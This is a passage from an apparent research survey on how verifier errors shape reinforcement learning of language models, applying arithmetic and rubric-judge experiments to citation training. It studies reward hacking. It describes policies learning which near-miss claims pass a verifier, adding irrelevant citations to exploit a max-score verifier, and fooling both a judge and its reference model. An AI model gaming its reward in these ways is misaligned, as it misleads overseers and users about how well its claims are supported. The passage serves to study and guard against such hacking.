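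Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. When each prompt had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the prompts had the same one, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. Training on a prompt where an answer is rejected makes the model less likely to give that answer on other prompts, and training on a prompt where it is accepted makes the model more likely to. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer had an effect.

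The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 points when each prompt had its own error and rose by 66 points when all prompts shared one.

Li, Pandey and Chen also compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors. Fixing the error shared by all prompts led to 98.7% accuracy, while fixing scattered errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

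### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, which explains most of the conflict between these experiments. Plesner and colleagues reversed results at random each time a problem came up, so no behavior consistently earned undeserved reward. In the arithmetic experiments, one trigger produced undeserved reward on every problem. The existing test suite also had persistent errors, but each was specific to one problem.

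Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this last difference may be why the test suite did so little harm, but nobody has measured how far the suite's errors are shared across problems. The small models and short training are other possible reasons.

The structure of a verifier's errors doesn't explain every result. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed at random, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The choice of policy model may therefore matter too, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

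A verifier's accuracy is still useful as a rough guide. In one experiment in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The best attribution verifiers score just under 80 on LLM-AggreFact, but this can't be compared directly with those figures because it is balanced accuracy on a different task, and errors in the human labels probably lower it.

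### What should carry over to citations

Random errors should have much the same effect in citation training, because the algorithm doesn't depend on what the rewards measure. But citation training may tolerate fewer errors in practice. The programming model gained 40 points from clean training, so losing one or two to errors hardly mattered. If 80% of a policy's claims are already supported, it can gain at most 20 points, so the same loss would matter more.

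The most relevant warning comes from the experiment with an arithmetic verifier that accepted near misses. Attribution verifiers often accept a similar kind of near miss, a claim that copies most of its source but gets one detail wrong. The arithmetic results suggest that starting with a model that already cites well would not make training safer. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, accepting near misses led to collapse at most settings instead of a plateau. They think this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding those answers taught it little.

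A verifier's preference for copied wording also affects every prompt, unlike its misreading of one unusual page. The multiplication results suggest that such a shared error is more likely to grow. But the shared error in that experiment was a single two-digit answer. Two sentences about different sources can both copy too much and still be wrong in unrelated ways, so the effect could be weaker for copied wording.

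In Godbole and Jia's tests on summaries and long answers, verifiers still caught about half of the most heavily copied unsupported claims. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy did not learn to rely on a programming term that earned undeserved reward only half the time, and a term that earned it 80% of the time delayed learning without causing complete collapse. These results are only partly reassuring, because the arithmetic verifier accepted the term at random, whereas many attribution verifiers always give the same verdict on the same text. A policy trained against such a verifier might learn which kinds of near miss pass.

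Padding is likely to recur where the reward has the same flaw. With a verifier such as *MiniCheck*, which keeps only the highest score from a claim's documents, an extra citation can raise the reward but never lower it, so a policy would have an incentive to add irrelevant ones. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalizing irrelevant reasons, and the equivalent here would be to check each citation separately and penalize those that don't help support the claim. Padding may be harder with web pages than with a fixed list of ten features, because the policy has to find pages that could plausibly pass.

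The finding that systematic wrong rejections do little harm is less likely to carry over to citation training. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy could switch to another format and still give the right answer. In citation training, the policy may have to copy more or say less to avoid wrong rejections, and measuring support alone would not show that the reports had become less useful.

Regular audits are also harder for citations. In the arithmetic experiments, using the exact verifier on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. For citations, people would have to supply the true labels, and they often disagree. Their labels would also be expensive. If a training step produces 256 reports with 20 claims each, and the verifier accepts 78% of the claims, checking a quarter of the accepted claims would take about 1,000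 human judgments per step, or about $1,000 at a dollar each.

### Experiments with judges of written answers

Some experiments use language models to judge written answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Rubric grading is more like citation checking than arithmetic is, but its results can't be checked exactly.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges on medical and scientific questions. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel (made up of frontier models, according to Gupta and Joshi) on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. During training with the weaker judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such rise with the stronger judge, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria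 that judge newly credited.

These figures come closest to showing what happens to a judge's errors on written text during training. They cover only newly credited criteria, so they are not rates of wrong acceptance. Models rather than people produced the reference labels.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. It also uses a stronger model to evaluate the trained policies, and it acknowledges that agreement with that model does not establish correctness. A policy can learn to fool the reference model as well as the verifier, as policies trained on reasoning judges did in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. A study that uses a model as its reference could therefore report success when the verifier and the reference share a weakness.

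### Training on claim support

Researchers have used attribution verifiers as rewards since at least 2023. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained summarizers with a reward from an entailment model, which judged whether the article supported the summary. They warned that greater consistency could make summaries less informative or closer to copies of the article.

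No study appears to have had people check an attribution verifier on a policy's claims both before and after training. The argument that training increases verifier error on claim support therefore relies on the experiments with other tasks.

A basic version of this check would cost far less than auditing every training step. Suppose the share of accepted claims that are unsupported rises from 10% before training to 20% afterwards. Labeling about 200 randomly chosen accepted claims at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At a dollar per judgment, that comes to about $400, or more if several people label each claim. To measure the wrong acceptance rate, people would also have to label a sample of the claims the verifier rejects.
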